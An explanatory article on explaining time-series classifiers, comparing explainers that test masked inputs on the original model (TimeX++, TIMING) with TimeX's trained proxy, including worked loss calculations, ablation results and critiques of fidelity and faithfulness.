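# Explaining sequence models through the original model or through a trained proxy

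## What are the two choices, and why do sequence models force one?

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose input has an order that matters, such as heart monitor readings, the words of a sentence or the hourly level of a river. Many sequence models are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few classes, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a heart trace. The accurate ones tend to be large neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it classified a particular trace as abnormal, which a doctor who has to act on the result may well want to know. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply such reasons. Most of its tools for sequences are post-hoc, meaning that after the model is trained, a separate procedure, the explainer, searches for the parts of the input that the prediction depended on.

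An explainer needs a model to check its findings against. It can use the original model, usually written f, whose prediction is being explained, or it can train a second model, called a proxy (many papers say "surrogate"), to imitate f. The need to choose is related to what happens when the explainer takes a sequence apart.

### A heart trace of ten steps

The simplest ordered data are time series, which Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) define in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* as sequences of real values recorded in temporal order. Each sensor records one channel, so the input from a monitor with several electrodes is a grid of time steps by channels. In a made-up trace with one channel and ten steps, steps 4 to 6 contain an abnormal beat and f returns "abnormal".

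| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attribution map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked with noise | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

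An attribution map gives each time step and channel a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) defines the scores so that only their order counts, with a higher score marking a more important step. A mask converts the map into ones for the steps to keep and zeros for the steps to discard. The mask in the table keeps every step that scores above 0.5.

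The obvious way to test whether the map is right is to keep the beat, remove everything else and see if f still returns "abnormal". Methods built on this idea currently dominate the explanation of time series, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), and the more successful ones learn a mask that hides as much of the input as possible without changing the prediction.

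The snag is that a network built for ten values cannot take three. Something has to stand in the seven empty places. *ShapeX* (2025) gives the usual recipe as a formula, where x is the trace, m the mask and b a filler value such as zero, the mean or random noise:

x′(t) = m(t) · x(t) + (1 − m(t)) · b(t)

Suppose f labels the full trace "abnormal" and the zero-filled one "normal". The map may have been wrong, with f relying on something outside the beat, perhaps the spacing before it. Or the map may have been right, and f gave a more or less arbitrary output because nothing in its training data looked like a trace that lies flat, jumps to 1.6 and falls flat again. The result is also ambiguous if f still returns "abnormal" for the zero-filled trace. The beat may have been enough, or the artificial jumps at its edges may have resembled an arrhythmia.

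### Out-of-distribution inputs

Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution because it differs from the data the model trained on, so the output may mean nothing. *TIMEX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the kept beat did occur in training, but only inside a whole trace. The paper's explainer, also called TimeX++, repairs masked inputs before passing them to f.

The problem is general. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses the example of language models, where a special MASK token often replaces a deleted word. When inputs contain values that were absent from training, the explanation depends on accidents such as the random seed, which has little to do with any pattern in the data. The paper also notes that the output might have been different if the training data had included the masked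 inputs, but the model would then have been different too.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction flipped to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when the researchers spared the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. They call this shift missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often each class is predicted on masked and clean inputs (formally, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies). An explainer that uses such predictions to calculate feature importance inherits the bias.

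### Why time series suffer more

Images and text have the problem as well, then. Several features of time series make it worse.

In a photograph the informative part is often a small region, and in a sentence each step from word to word carries information. As Queen and colleagues observe, neighbouring steps in a time series may hardly differ, and the pattern appears only over a segment or a long trend. The information is in the shape of the series, which masking changes. The synthetic series in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) each consist of 150 steps of noise with one hidden pattern: a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. Keeping half of a rising trend and setting the rest to zero produces a ramp that ends in a sudden drop. Setting the middle of a raised stretch to zero adds two level shifts that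 were not in the original series.

Zero is also a real value. In the table it lies a little below the resting line, where it could be mistaken for an electrode fault. Analysts often standardise a series first, shifting and scaling it so that its mean is zero. Zero is then the average reading, not a sign that data is absent. In an earlier paper, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) suggested that a classifier may come to associate a filler value with one class. Replacing the important steps with that value would then strengthen the prediction that the test was meant to disrupt.

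Their experiments fit this suspicion. Across four public datasets, two network designs and five attribution methods, they overwrote steps in order of supposed importance and recorded how the predicted probability changed. With one of the two networks on FordB, a two-class dataset, predictions for series from one class hardly changed with any filler, while predictions for the other class often changed a lot. They also tried constant fillers from −2 to 2 on the standardised data, and in that case study values around 0.5 had the most effect. If zero were neutral, we would not expect such uneven results. But the experiments only show that the classes differ, and the cause remains a hypothesis.

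The fault is also hard for people to see in sequence data. A grey box in the middle of a photograph looks wrong to anyone, but a zeroed stretch of a sensor reading may look like a quiet stretch. Meng and colleagues warn that explanations drawn from the zeroed reading can be just as meaningless.

Replacing masked values with noise instead of zeros does not reliably keep a series realistic. Liu and colleagues measured how far masked series lie from real ones on two synthetic datasets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower for closer matches, was 0.14 for zeros and 0.29 for noise on the first dataset, and 0.40 and 0.50 on the second. The maximum mean discrepancy reversed the order on both datasets and put noise nearest to the real data, so which filler is most realistic depends on the measure. The wider claim that masking is a bigger problem for time series than for images or text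 rests mostly on arguments like these, which seem sound, and much less on direct comparisons.

### Repair the input or train a proxy

There are two main responses. The first keeps f exactly as it is and repairs the input. Instead of zeros, the seven empty places receive values that a real recording might plausibly have had there, so that f gets a complete and ordinary-looking trace with the abnormal beat inside. Meng and colleagues do this with a generative model, a network that has learned from the training data to produce realistic values for the gaps. In principle one would fill the gaps in many plausible ways and average the outputs of f:

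f(kept part) = average of f(kept part + plausible filling)

TimeX++ belongs to this family, though it builds its inputs differently. The predictions come from f, the model being explained, but the filling adds material that was not in the real trace and may itself affect the prediction.

The second response leaves the masked inputs strange and trains a proxy on them. In TimeX, the explainer of Queen and colleagues, the proxy receives masked traces during training and learns to match f's outputs on the full traces. A flat line with a beat in the middle is then no longer an unfamiliar input for the proxy. However, the proxy has its own parameters, so the explanation comes through a different model from f.

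Sridhar and colleagues sort earlier remedies into three groups: those that replace the missing parts with something realistic, those that retrain the model on masked inputs, and those that change its architecture. They propose fitting a small correction to the outputs of a frozen model. Retraining f itself would also remove the strangeness, but the hospital's classifier would no longer be the one that made the prediction. A proxy avoids this problem because f stays in use and a separate model is trained instead.

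### Two meanings of "white box"

Much of the disagreement between the two camps concerns the term "white box", which has two meanings that writers do not always distinguish.

The term "white box" has two meanings. In the first, a white box is a model simple enough for a person to read. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, use "white box model" and "interpretable model" as synonyms, and one of their examples is a decision tree of depth three, which a person can follow by answering a few yes-or-no questions. The second meaning is about access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. With black-box access, a user can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A network with billions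 of parameters can be a white box in the second sense and still be too complex to read.

To build TimeX's proxy, Queen and colleagues copy the weights of the original's encoder, the part of the network that turns a trace into an internal summary, and fine-tune the copy on masked traces. They describe the proxy as "inherently-interpretable", and Liu and colleagues call it a white-box model. The proxy is open to inspection, but its encoder is no simpler than the original's. Users can read the attribution map that comes with each prediction, but nobody can follow the calculation as they could follow a decision tree. The usual argument for readable models, that a person can check the whole reasoning by eye, therefore does not apply to this proxy.

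### Fidelity, faithfulness and the task

A proxy is usually judged by its fidelity, the measured agreement between its outputs and the original model's on a stated set of inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, traces this practice back to the 1990s. If the proxy and the original give the same class to 970 traces out of 1,000, fidelity on those 1,000 traces is 97 per cent. The figure applies only to those inputs, and fidelity over the whole training set may differ a good deal from fidelity in the neighbourhood of a single trace. Papers on time series often use a related measure, label consistency, which is agreement between the prediction on the full input and the prediction on the explanation. In TimeX++ the original model f makes both predictions, whereas in TimeX the proxy makes the second.

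*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a program rated a defendant as high-risk may leave a judge worse off than no explanation.

Two models can agree on outputs and still rely on different parts of the input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair of models scored 0.718 on their answers and 0.451 on which sentences mattered. These models were not trained to imitate one another, so the figures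 do not apply directly to proxies. Even careful definitions can mix faithfulness with fidelity. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, define faithfulness as an explainer's ability to reflect the model's reasoning, "i.e." to predict the model's output from the explanation, but predicting the output is much closer to fidelity.

Explaining the model also differs from explaining the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. Suppose a heart classifier has learned to recognise the hum of the machine used on the cardiac ward. A faithful explanation would point to the hum. A cardiologist would point to the heartbeat, which is the right evidence about the heart but doesn't explain the classifier's output. Liu and colleagues state that they explain the model's output rather than the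 true label, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat this in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, their extended version of TimeX++.

In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear model. Eshbaugh then trained a linear proxy to imitate the network. The proxy matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, worse than the ordinary linear model. This is one dataset and a very simple kind of proxy, but it shows that high fidelity to a model doesn't guarantee that the proxy captures what makes the model accurate.

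### The dispute

Queen and colleagues, who introduced TimeX in 2023, argued that masking can shift a fixed model's behaviour unpredictably, so an explainer should learn through a proxy trained on masked inputs and constrained to behave like the original. In 2024 Liu and colleagues objected that such a proxy requires access to the original's structure and parameters, and that a proxy that behaves like the original may still not explain it. Their method, TimeX++, keeps the original model and generates inputs that resemble its training data. In 2026 Zheng and colleagues extended TimeX++, while Oublal and colleagues repeated both objections to TimeX but also criticised TimeX++, arguing that its explanations remain out-of-distribution.

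## How does an explainer train a proxy, and what does the proxy preserve?

TimeX explains classifiers that have two parts. The encoder, G, summarises a trace, x, as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the predictor, F, turns the embedding into a probability for each class, so the original model is f(x) = F(G(x)). All the possible embeddings make up a latent space, where traces that the classifier treats alike tend to have embeddings that are close together.

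The proxy has the same two parts, written here as G′ and F′. A third network, the generator, produces the masks. Queen and colleagues train all three networks together while f stays frozen.

### From scores to a binary mask

The generator is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes the full trace and gives the value at each time step and channel a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping that value. During training, a value with a score of 0.9 stays in about nine masks out of ten. The user receives these scores as the attribution map.

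Random masks are hard to train with gradients. A network trains by small changes to its parameters, and the gradient gives the direction of change that lowers the loss. But a mask contains only zeros and ones, so raising a score from 0.61 to 0.62 usually leaves the mask unchanged. The gradient is then zero, and the generator can't learn from it. TimeX gets around this with a smooth approximation of the random draw (the Gumbel-Softmax trick) and a straight-through estimator. The estimator uses hard zeros and ones to calculate the network's output, then calculates the gradient as if a smooth function had been used instead, which deliberately makes the gradient slightly inaccurate. In their appendix, Queen and colleagues concede that the estimator has "little theoretical justification" but point to its results in practice.

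Multiplying the trace by the scores themselves gives a soft mask, which is easier to use because it has ordinary gradients, but it can change the shape of a series without removing anything. Suppose f classifies a trace by which reading is the largest, and the largest is 4.0 at step 3, with a reading of 1.0 at step 7. If a soft mask gives step 3 a score of 0.4 and step 7 a score of 0.9, the masked readings are 1.6 and 0.9. Step 3 is still the largest, so the proxy returns the right class and training doesn't correct the scores, even though the attribution map wrongly ranks step 7 above step 3. A binary mask either keeps the 4.0 reading or removes it, and removing it also removes the pattern that f relies on.

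### A copy of the encoder

The masked trace goes to G′. Because G′ starts as a copy of G, it does not have to learn the data from scratch.

TimeX has two ways to hide the discarded steps. In a transformer, the representation of each step is a weighted mixture of information from other steps, and attention masking sets the weights of discarded steps to zero, so no filler value is needed. Where this does not work, for example because of the network's design, TimeX fills the gaps with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the real readings for that step and channel. This noise is much like that in the ten-step example and no more realistic, but here G′ trains on it.

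F′ then turns the embeddings from G′ into class probabilities. Queen and colleagues train F′ to agree with F, although "agree" can have more than one meaning, as the label loss below shows.

### Matching relations between traces

Queen and colleagues decided against requiring G′ to give the masked trace the same embedding that G gives the full trace, although this would be the most direct way to make G′ imitate G. They argue that explanations and full traces may need differently arranged latent spaces, and that strict alignment would stop G′ from learning features of the explanations that G does not represent.

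Their alternative, model behaviour consistency, compares pairs of traces. If G places two full traces close together, G′ should place their masked versions close together too. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. With N traces in a training batch, z for the original's embeddings, z′ for the proxy's and s for similarity, the loss is

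L(behaviour) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ( s(zᵢ, zⱼ) − s(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) )²

Three traces are enough to work it through by hand.

| Pair of traces | Similarity in original | Similarity in proxy | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The squared differences add up to 0.05. The double sum counts every pair twice, which makes 0.10. It also compares each trace with itself, but that similarity is 1 in both spaces, so it adds nothing. Dividing by N² = 9 gives about 0.011. Most of this comes from traces 1 and 3, which the proxy places too close together, so training would mainly push those two apart.

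Rotating every proxy embedding by the same angle would not change the loss, because the similarities between embeddings would stay the same. The proxy therefore preserves how the traces are arranged relative to one another, but not their absolute positions. It preserves this arrangement only to the extent that the training batches cover it. For the heart data, each batch held 16 traces, which gives 120 distinct pairs.

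The loss needs only embeddings, so the task does not have to be classification. Queen and colleagues also tried it on a forecasting model, replacing the comparison of class probabilities with squared error. They show only two examples, too few to test how well it works for forecasting.

### The other three losses

Label consistency applies the same idea to the outputs. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical. With y for the original's probabilities and y′ for the proxy's, the printed formula is

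L(label) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( JS(yᵢ, yⱼ) − JS(y′ᵢ, y′ⱼ) )²

So if f gives two traces very different probabilities, the proxy should do so as well.

These two losses alone would not produce a useful mask. A generator that kept the whole trace would make imitation easy and explain nothing. TimeX therefore penalises each score p for its distance from a fixed probability r, through the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

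L(prior) = Σ [ p · log(p/r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ]

In nearly all the experiments r was 0.5. At that value, the penalty discourages scores near 0 and near 1 equally, so it doesn't favor short masks. It is 0 for a score of 0.5, about 0.37 for a score of 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.69 for a score of 0 or 1. A step that makes no difference to the proxy can stay at 0.5 without penalty, so it is randomly included in the mask half the time. Raising a useful step's score to 0.9 increases the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if the consistency losses fall by more. Important steps therefore stand out by their higher scores.

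A lower r favours short masks. At r = 0.1, a score of 0.1 incurs no penalty and a score of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 1.76. Queen and colleagues used this setting for PAM, a dataset of human activities recorded with body sensors, and suggest lower values wherever the important pattern is likely to be brief. They also tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 on one synthetic dataset, where low values made the maps worse and quality was stable from about 0.4 upwards.

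The last loss favours connected segments over scattered steps. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring scores and divides by the size of the input:

L(smooth) = (1/(T · d)) · Σ | p(t) − p(t + 1) |

where T is the number of time steps and d the number of channels. The attribution map in the ten-step example, with its three high scores side by side, has a loss of 0.16. If the same ten scores were rearranged so that the high ones stood apart (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the loss would be 0.43. This suits a heartbeat, which lasts for several steps. It is also an assumption about what explanations look like, and it would count against a correct map if f really did rely on isolated readings. TimeX switches the term off for PAM.

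The total is a weighted sum:

L = L(behaviour) + λ₁ · L(label) + λ₂ · ( L(prior) + λ₃ · L(smooth) )

The main experiments used weights of 1, 2 and 2 for every dataset except PAM. This is reassuring, since a method with this many terms could easily depend on careful tuning of the weights.

### Three reasons for a separate model

Queen and colleagues give three reasons for learning explanations through a second model in this way.

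The first and strongest reason is that the explainer avoids the out-of-distribution problem, because f never has to process a masked trace. However, this means that training never tests how f itself would respond to the part of the trace that the mask keeps.

The second argument is that embeddings and outputs together describe a model's behaviour more fully than outputs alone. Most perturbation methods look for a mask that preserves the predicted label. But a model can give two traces the same label for different reasons, and the embeddings may show the difference. This seems right, but comparing embeddings doesn't require a proxy. An explainer with access to G could compare G's embeddings of full traces with those of realistically repaired ones.

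The third reason is flexibility. Matching pairwise relations is stricter than matching labels but looser than matching every embedding, so G′ can still organise its own space of explanations. TimeX learns landmarks in that space, each a point that represents a group of similar explanations. A cardiologist could then look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of separate maps. Training starts with 50 landmarks and keeps their updates from affecting the explanations. Landmarks with few traces nearby are dropped afterwards. On the heart data, groups formed around landmarks matched the true classes better than groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, though neither score was high. The normalised mutual information was 0.191 for landmarks and 0.147 for k-means, where 1 would be a perfect match.

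Queen and colleagues add in the appendix that keeping f for the predictions avoids the loss of accuracy often seen in models with built-in explanations.

### Could the proxy swap its classes?

The label loss has an odd property. It compares differences between outputs, and those differences stay the same if the proxy exchanges its classes.

For example, the original model might give one trace a 0.9 probability of "abnormal" and another 0.2. A proxy with the two labels swapped would give them 0.1 and 0.8.

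| | Probability of "abnormal", trace 1 | Probability of "abnormal", trace 2 | JS between the two traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| Swapped proxy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.275 |

The label loss is zero even though the proxy classifies the abnormal trace as normal and the normal trace as abnormal. Behaviour consistency does not detect the error because it applies to the embeddings, before F′ assigns classes. The two mask penalties do not involve classes. The total loss, as printed, therefore does not distinguish a correct proxy from one with its labels swapped.

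This conflicts with the definition of model behaviour consistency in the same paper, where Queen and colleagues require the proxy's prediction to be close to the original's "for every sample". Their appendix does not restate the loss. Their guide to TimeX's released code identifies the file that contains the behaviour-consistency loss, but does not give the formula for the label loss that would resolve the conflict.

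One of two likely safeguards against swapped class labels is the proxy's initial weights. Liu and colleagues describe TimeX's proxy as a copy of the whole classifier. If F′ starts with the weights of F, its classes are already correct and nothing in the loss pushes it to swap them. But Queen and colleagues mention copying only the encoder. If F′ were freshly initialised, the loss as printed would not favour the correct labels.

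The other possibility is that the formula is a misprint or a simplification, and the experiments compared the two models trace by trace. Liu and colleagues write that TimeX++ uses "the same" Jensen–Shannon divergence as TimeX, and the loss they print computes the divergence between the two models' predictions for each trace, then averages the results. For the two traces above, the divergences would be 0.37 and 0.19, which average 0.28 instead of zero, so training would correct a swap quickly.

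The published scores for attribution maps could not show whether the proxy had swapped the classes. The maps come from the generator, not from F′, and a proxy with swapped classes might still need the same heartbeat to tell the traces apart. A swap would matter to someone who used the proxy's prediction to check an individual explanation. More generally, it helps to ask which differences between two models would change the loss. Even a loss that compared labels trace by trace would only make the two models' outputs agree, and a mask can indicate the label without containing the evidence the original model used.

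### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or replaces one component to see how much it contributed. Queen and colleagues ran theirs on three datasets. The ECG dataset contains one-second heart recordings, where the part known to be important is the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each beat. The other two datasets are synthetic. FreqShapes has spikes that recur every 10 or 17 steps, and SeqComb-MV has rising and falling stretches spread over four channels. The scores are AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the attribution map is better at ranking the important parts above the rest.

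| Version of TimeX | ECG | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.4721 | 0.8324 | 0.6878 |
| Soft masks instead of binary | 0.4014 | 0.6695 | 0.5694 |
| SimCLR alignment instead of behaviour consistency | 0.4767 | 0.7014 | 0.6645 |
| Label consistency alone | 0.3704 | 0.2629 | 0.0788 |
| Behaviour consistency alone | 0.1615 | 0.2316 | 0.0761 |

Binary masks improved results on all three datasets by 18 to 24 per cent, which fits the argument about distorted shapes. But on SeqComb-MV, soft masks had higher precision (0.87 against 0.83), so a larger share of the steps they selected was correct.

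The new loss, behaviour consistency, did badly everywhere when used alone. On ECG it reached about a third of the full score, while label consistency alone reached more than three quarters. On the synthetic data neither loss worked alone. In SeqComb-MV the important stretches fill roughly 4 per cent of the grid, so random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.04. Each loss alone did not do much better than that, but together they reached 0.69.

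Queen and colleagues conclude that no single state of a model captures its behaviour, and that a proxy should match several. The jump on the synthetic data would be hard to explain if the second loss were redundant. However, part of the jump may also come from the penalties on the mask, which have relatively more influence when one consistency loss is removed. Queen and colleagues mention no retuning to make up for this.

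The SimCLR row replaces the new second loss with an older method to test whether the new one is needed. SimCLR trains the proxy to place its embedding of a masked trace close to the original model's embedding of the same trace and far from those of 32 other traces. This is similar to the direct alignment that Queen and colleagues argued against, yet it scored 0.4767 on ECG, slightly above the full version's 0.4721. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.002, so the result is best read as a tie. SimCLR found more of the QRS interval but also selected more irrelevant steps, and its precision was 0.49, against 0.57 for the full version.

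Behaviour consistency did clearly better than SimCLR on FreqShapes and slightly better on SeqComb-MV. On the third dataset, the only real one, SimCLR did about as well. Behaviour consistency also takes less compute, because SimCLR has to process the additional traces. The evidence therefore supports tying the proxy to the original's latent space in some way, but gives much weaker support for doing so through pairwise distances. None of these experiments tests faithfulness directly, because AUPRC compares the map with the part of the trace that ought to matter, and f may not have used that part.

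### What later explainers kept

TimeX led most of the comparisons in its 2023 paper, but later explainers have reported better results. Liu and colleagues note in the code for TimeX++ that their experiments are based on TimeX. Their explainer keeps much of the TimeX design: the transformer that generates mask probabilities, the straight-through estimator, the penalty with r = 0.5 and the smoothness term. It has no proxy, so it drops the copied encoder and behaviour consistency.

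The 2026 extension by Zheng and colleagues keeps the same mask generator and penalties for attribution maps. It also produces counterfactuals, which are altered traces that would have received a different class. For these, it lowers r to 0.1 so that the changes stay within a small part of the trace. Oublal and colleagues still used both TimeX and TimeX++ as baselines in January 2026. *ShapeX* departs further from the design by explaining predictions through shapelets, which are short characteristic segments of a series, instead of scoring each time step separately.

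## How can an explainer keep the original model and give it inputs it recognises?

An explainer that keeps the original model f has to either use f to classify masked traces, which TimeX never does, or find some other input that f can handle.

### Learned masks and gradients

An older line of work learns masks by testing them on f. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes three such explainers. Dynamask (2021) learns a score for every time step by altering the low-scoring readings and checking how much f's output changes. Extrmask (2023) also learns the replacement values instead of using a fixed rule. ContraLSP (2024) tries to keep the altered traces close to real ones with contrastive learning, which trains a network on examples of what should end up alike and what should not. All three get their evidence from f itself, but the quality of that evidence depends on the quality of the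 replacement values.

Gradient methods don't need to remove anything. The gradient of f's output with respect to one reading tells how much the output would change if that reading moved slightly. Integrated gradients, a general method from 2017, averages these gradients along a path from a blank trace, usually all zeros, to the real one. With f(x) as the probability of the predicted class, the score for step t is

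IG(t) = x(t) · average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂f(α · x)/∂x(t)

A reading's score is positive if the reading raised the probability and negative if it lowered it. The scores add up to f's output for the real trace minus its output for the blank one, a property called completeness.

However, the path itself runs through unusual inputs. Halfway along it, the ten-step heart trace has a beat of 0.8, −0.35 and 0.45 on a resting line of 0.15. This trace has no flat gaps, but f's training data may contain no heartbeats at half strength, let alone at a tenth.

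Jang and colleagues' second objection is that scaling all the readings together preserves the relations between them. Suppose that f only checks whether step 4 is higher than step 7. In the heart trace these readings are 1.6 and 0.4, and the comparison has the same result at every point on the path except zero, so the gradients don't reflect it.

Their method, TIMING, scales some of the readings and leaves the others at their real values:

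z(α) = α · m · x + (1 − m) · x

The mask m is 1 for readings that move and 0 for those that stay, the reverse of a mask that marks what to keep. If step 7 stays at 0.4 while step 4 grows from zero, the comparison between them flips at α = 0.25, when step 4 reaches 0.4. A smooth version of f would have a gradient there. A step's score is averaged over random choices of m in which that step moves. TIMING holds whole segments fixed, because holding scattered single readings would break up the patterns in the series. It also picks a new m at each point on the path, which avoids repeating the whole calculation for every mask. Completeness is no longer guaranteed, meaning the scores may not add up to the change in output.

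In an ablation on hospital records, Jang and colleagues replaced readings with zeros one at a time, in order of their scores, and added up the changes in f's prediction. The total was 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients, at most 0.354 when random single readings stayed fixed, and 0.366 when segments did. When averages replaced the readings instead, the totals were 0.172, 0.175 and 0.177. The order fits the argument, but the gains are small next to standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.01, and the test gives f zero-filled inputs. A partly scaled trace is closer to the real one, reading by reading, but it can have jumps at the edges of the fixed segments, so it isn't necessarily more like the inputs f was trained on.

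### The information bottleneck

TimeX++ takes on the problem directly by training a network to produce inputs that f should recognise. Its objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what matters for some purpose. With X for the trace, Y for its label and X′ for the part that the mask keeps, the explainer looks for the mask that maximises

I(Y; X′) − α · I(X; X′)

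I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards an informative explanation, the second penalises one that carries over too much of the trace, and α sets the balance between them. Liu and colleagues keep this structure but replace both terms.

They drop the first because of signalling, in which the choice of mask reveals the label even though the kept part is not the reason for it. They replace it with label consistency, measured by running f on a series built from the explanation.

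The second term is hard to estimate for long series, and it can also favour the wrong explanation. In an example from the paper's appendix, the early readings are coin flips, each 0 or 1. Reading n is the sum of n such flips plus random noise, and the label depends only on whether reading n exceeds n/2. The natural explanation is reading n alone. But a continuous value carries infinite mutual information with the trace that contains it, so the penalty rules it out. With n = 10, the nine earlier flips carry only nine bits, so the bottleneck favours nine readings that only partly predict the label over the single reading that determines it. In practice, computers store numbers to finite precision, so the mutual information is finite, but reading n would still carry far more than nine bits.

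Liu and colleagues therefore want to directly penalise both the number of readings the mask keeps and the entropy of each mask entry. Entropy measures how undecided an entry is. It is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so this penalty should push entries towards 0 or 1. They then simplify the two penalties into the Kullback–Leibler term that TimeX already used, with its fixed probability r.

The simplification doesn't work as printed, because the entropy changes sign. At the usual setting of r = 0.5, the Kullback–Leibler term for a score p equals

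log 2 − entropy(p)

In the derivation, the "compactness" term is meant to reduce entropy and favour short masks. In the main experiments, minimising it makes the entropy as large as possible and, as in TimeX, doesn't favour short masks. This weakens the claim that the loss follows from information theory, although it doesn't make the explainer worse in practice.

### From a mask to a series that f can classify

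The mask comes from a transformer with the same structure as TimeX's. TimeX++ then builds two series from it. The reference keeps the readings inside the mask and fills the rest with the same kind of random noise as in TimeX. The second series is the one that f classifies. A small network, the generator, receives the mask and the full trace and produces it:

x̃ = Ψ(m, x)

The total loss has four parts:

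L = L(label) + α · L(mask) + β · ( L(distribution) + L(reference) )

L(label) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between f's predictions for the real series and for the generated one. L(mask) combines the Kullback–Leibler term with the smoothness penalty from TimeX. L(distribution) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of real and generated series, and is meant to keep the generated series realistic. L(reference) is the average squared difference between the generated series and the noise-filled reference. The main experiments use α = 2 and β = 1 for every dataset.

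Matching a series to random noise may seem an odd aim for a network that should produce realistic traces. But the noise is drawn afresh each time and the generator never sees it, so the best it can do at a discarded step is to return the average reading. If μ is the mean at that step and σ² the variance, the expected cost there is

(x̃ − μ)² + σ²

So the reference term asks the generator to copy what the mask keeps and to return something close to the average elsewhere.

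### How realistic are the generated series?

Liu and colleagues compared the generated series with the real data on four synthetic datasets, and Zheng and colleagues report the same results in their extension. The table compares TimeX++ with the best of three simple fillers (zeros, averages and noise). The two measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), are lower when the match is closer.

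| Dataset | KL, TimeX++ | KL, best filler | MMD, TimeX++ | MMD, best filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.096 | 0.144 (zeros) | 0.016 | 0.024 (noise) |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.060 | 0.325 (averages) | 0.078 | 0.009 (noise) |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.038 | 0.455 (averages) | 0.014 | 0.026 (noise) |
| LowVar | 0.538 | 0.571 (averages) | 0.073 | 0.095 (averages) |

TimeX++ has the lowest KL divergence on all four datasets, but its training loss includes a KL term, so MMD is a more independent check. The MMD results are mixed. On SeqComb-UV, TimeX++ has by far the best KL divergence (0.0598) but a much worse MMD than noise (0.0777 against 0.0085). On LowVar it is only slightly ahead on both measures. The likelihood of the generated series under a density fitted to the real data is also highest for TimeX++ on every dataset, though only narrowly on LowVar. Overall, the generated series seem closer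 to the data than masked ones, but Zheng and colleagues overstate this when they write that their distribution penalty "mathematically eliminates" the out-of-distribution problem.

They also describe that penalty in two ways that would train different generators. In their general objective, it compares the generated series with real data, but in their description of the attribution generator, it compares the series with the noise-filled reference, which would pull the series towards noise.

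### Could the generator put back what the mask removed?

The TimeX++ generator receives the full trace, including the steps the mask discards, whereas an ordinary gap-filler would see only the steps the mask keeps. A generator that copied the full trace would score perfectly on every measure of realism, and f would return the original prediction regardless of the mask. The papers don't discuss this kind of leakage, so what follows is inference from the loss and the ablations.

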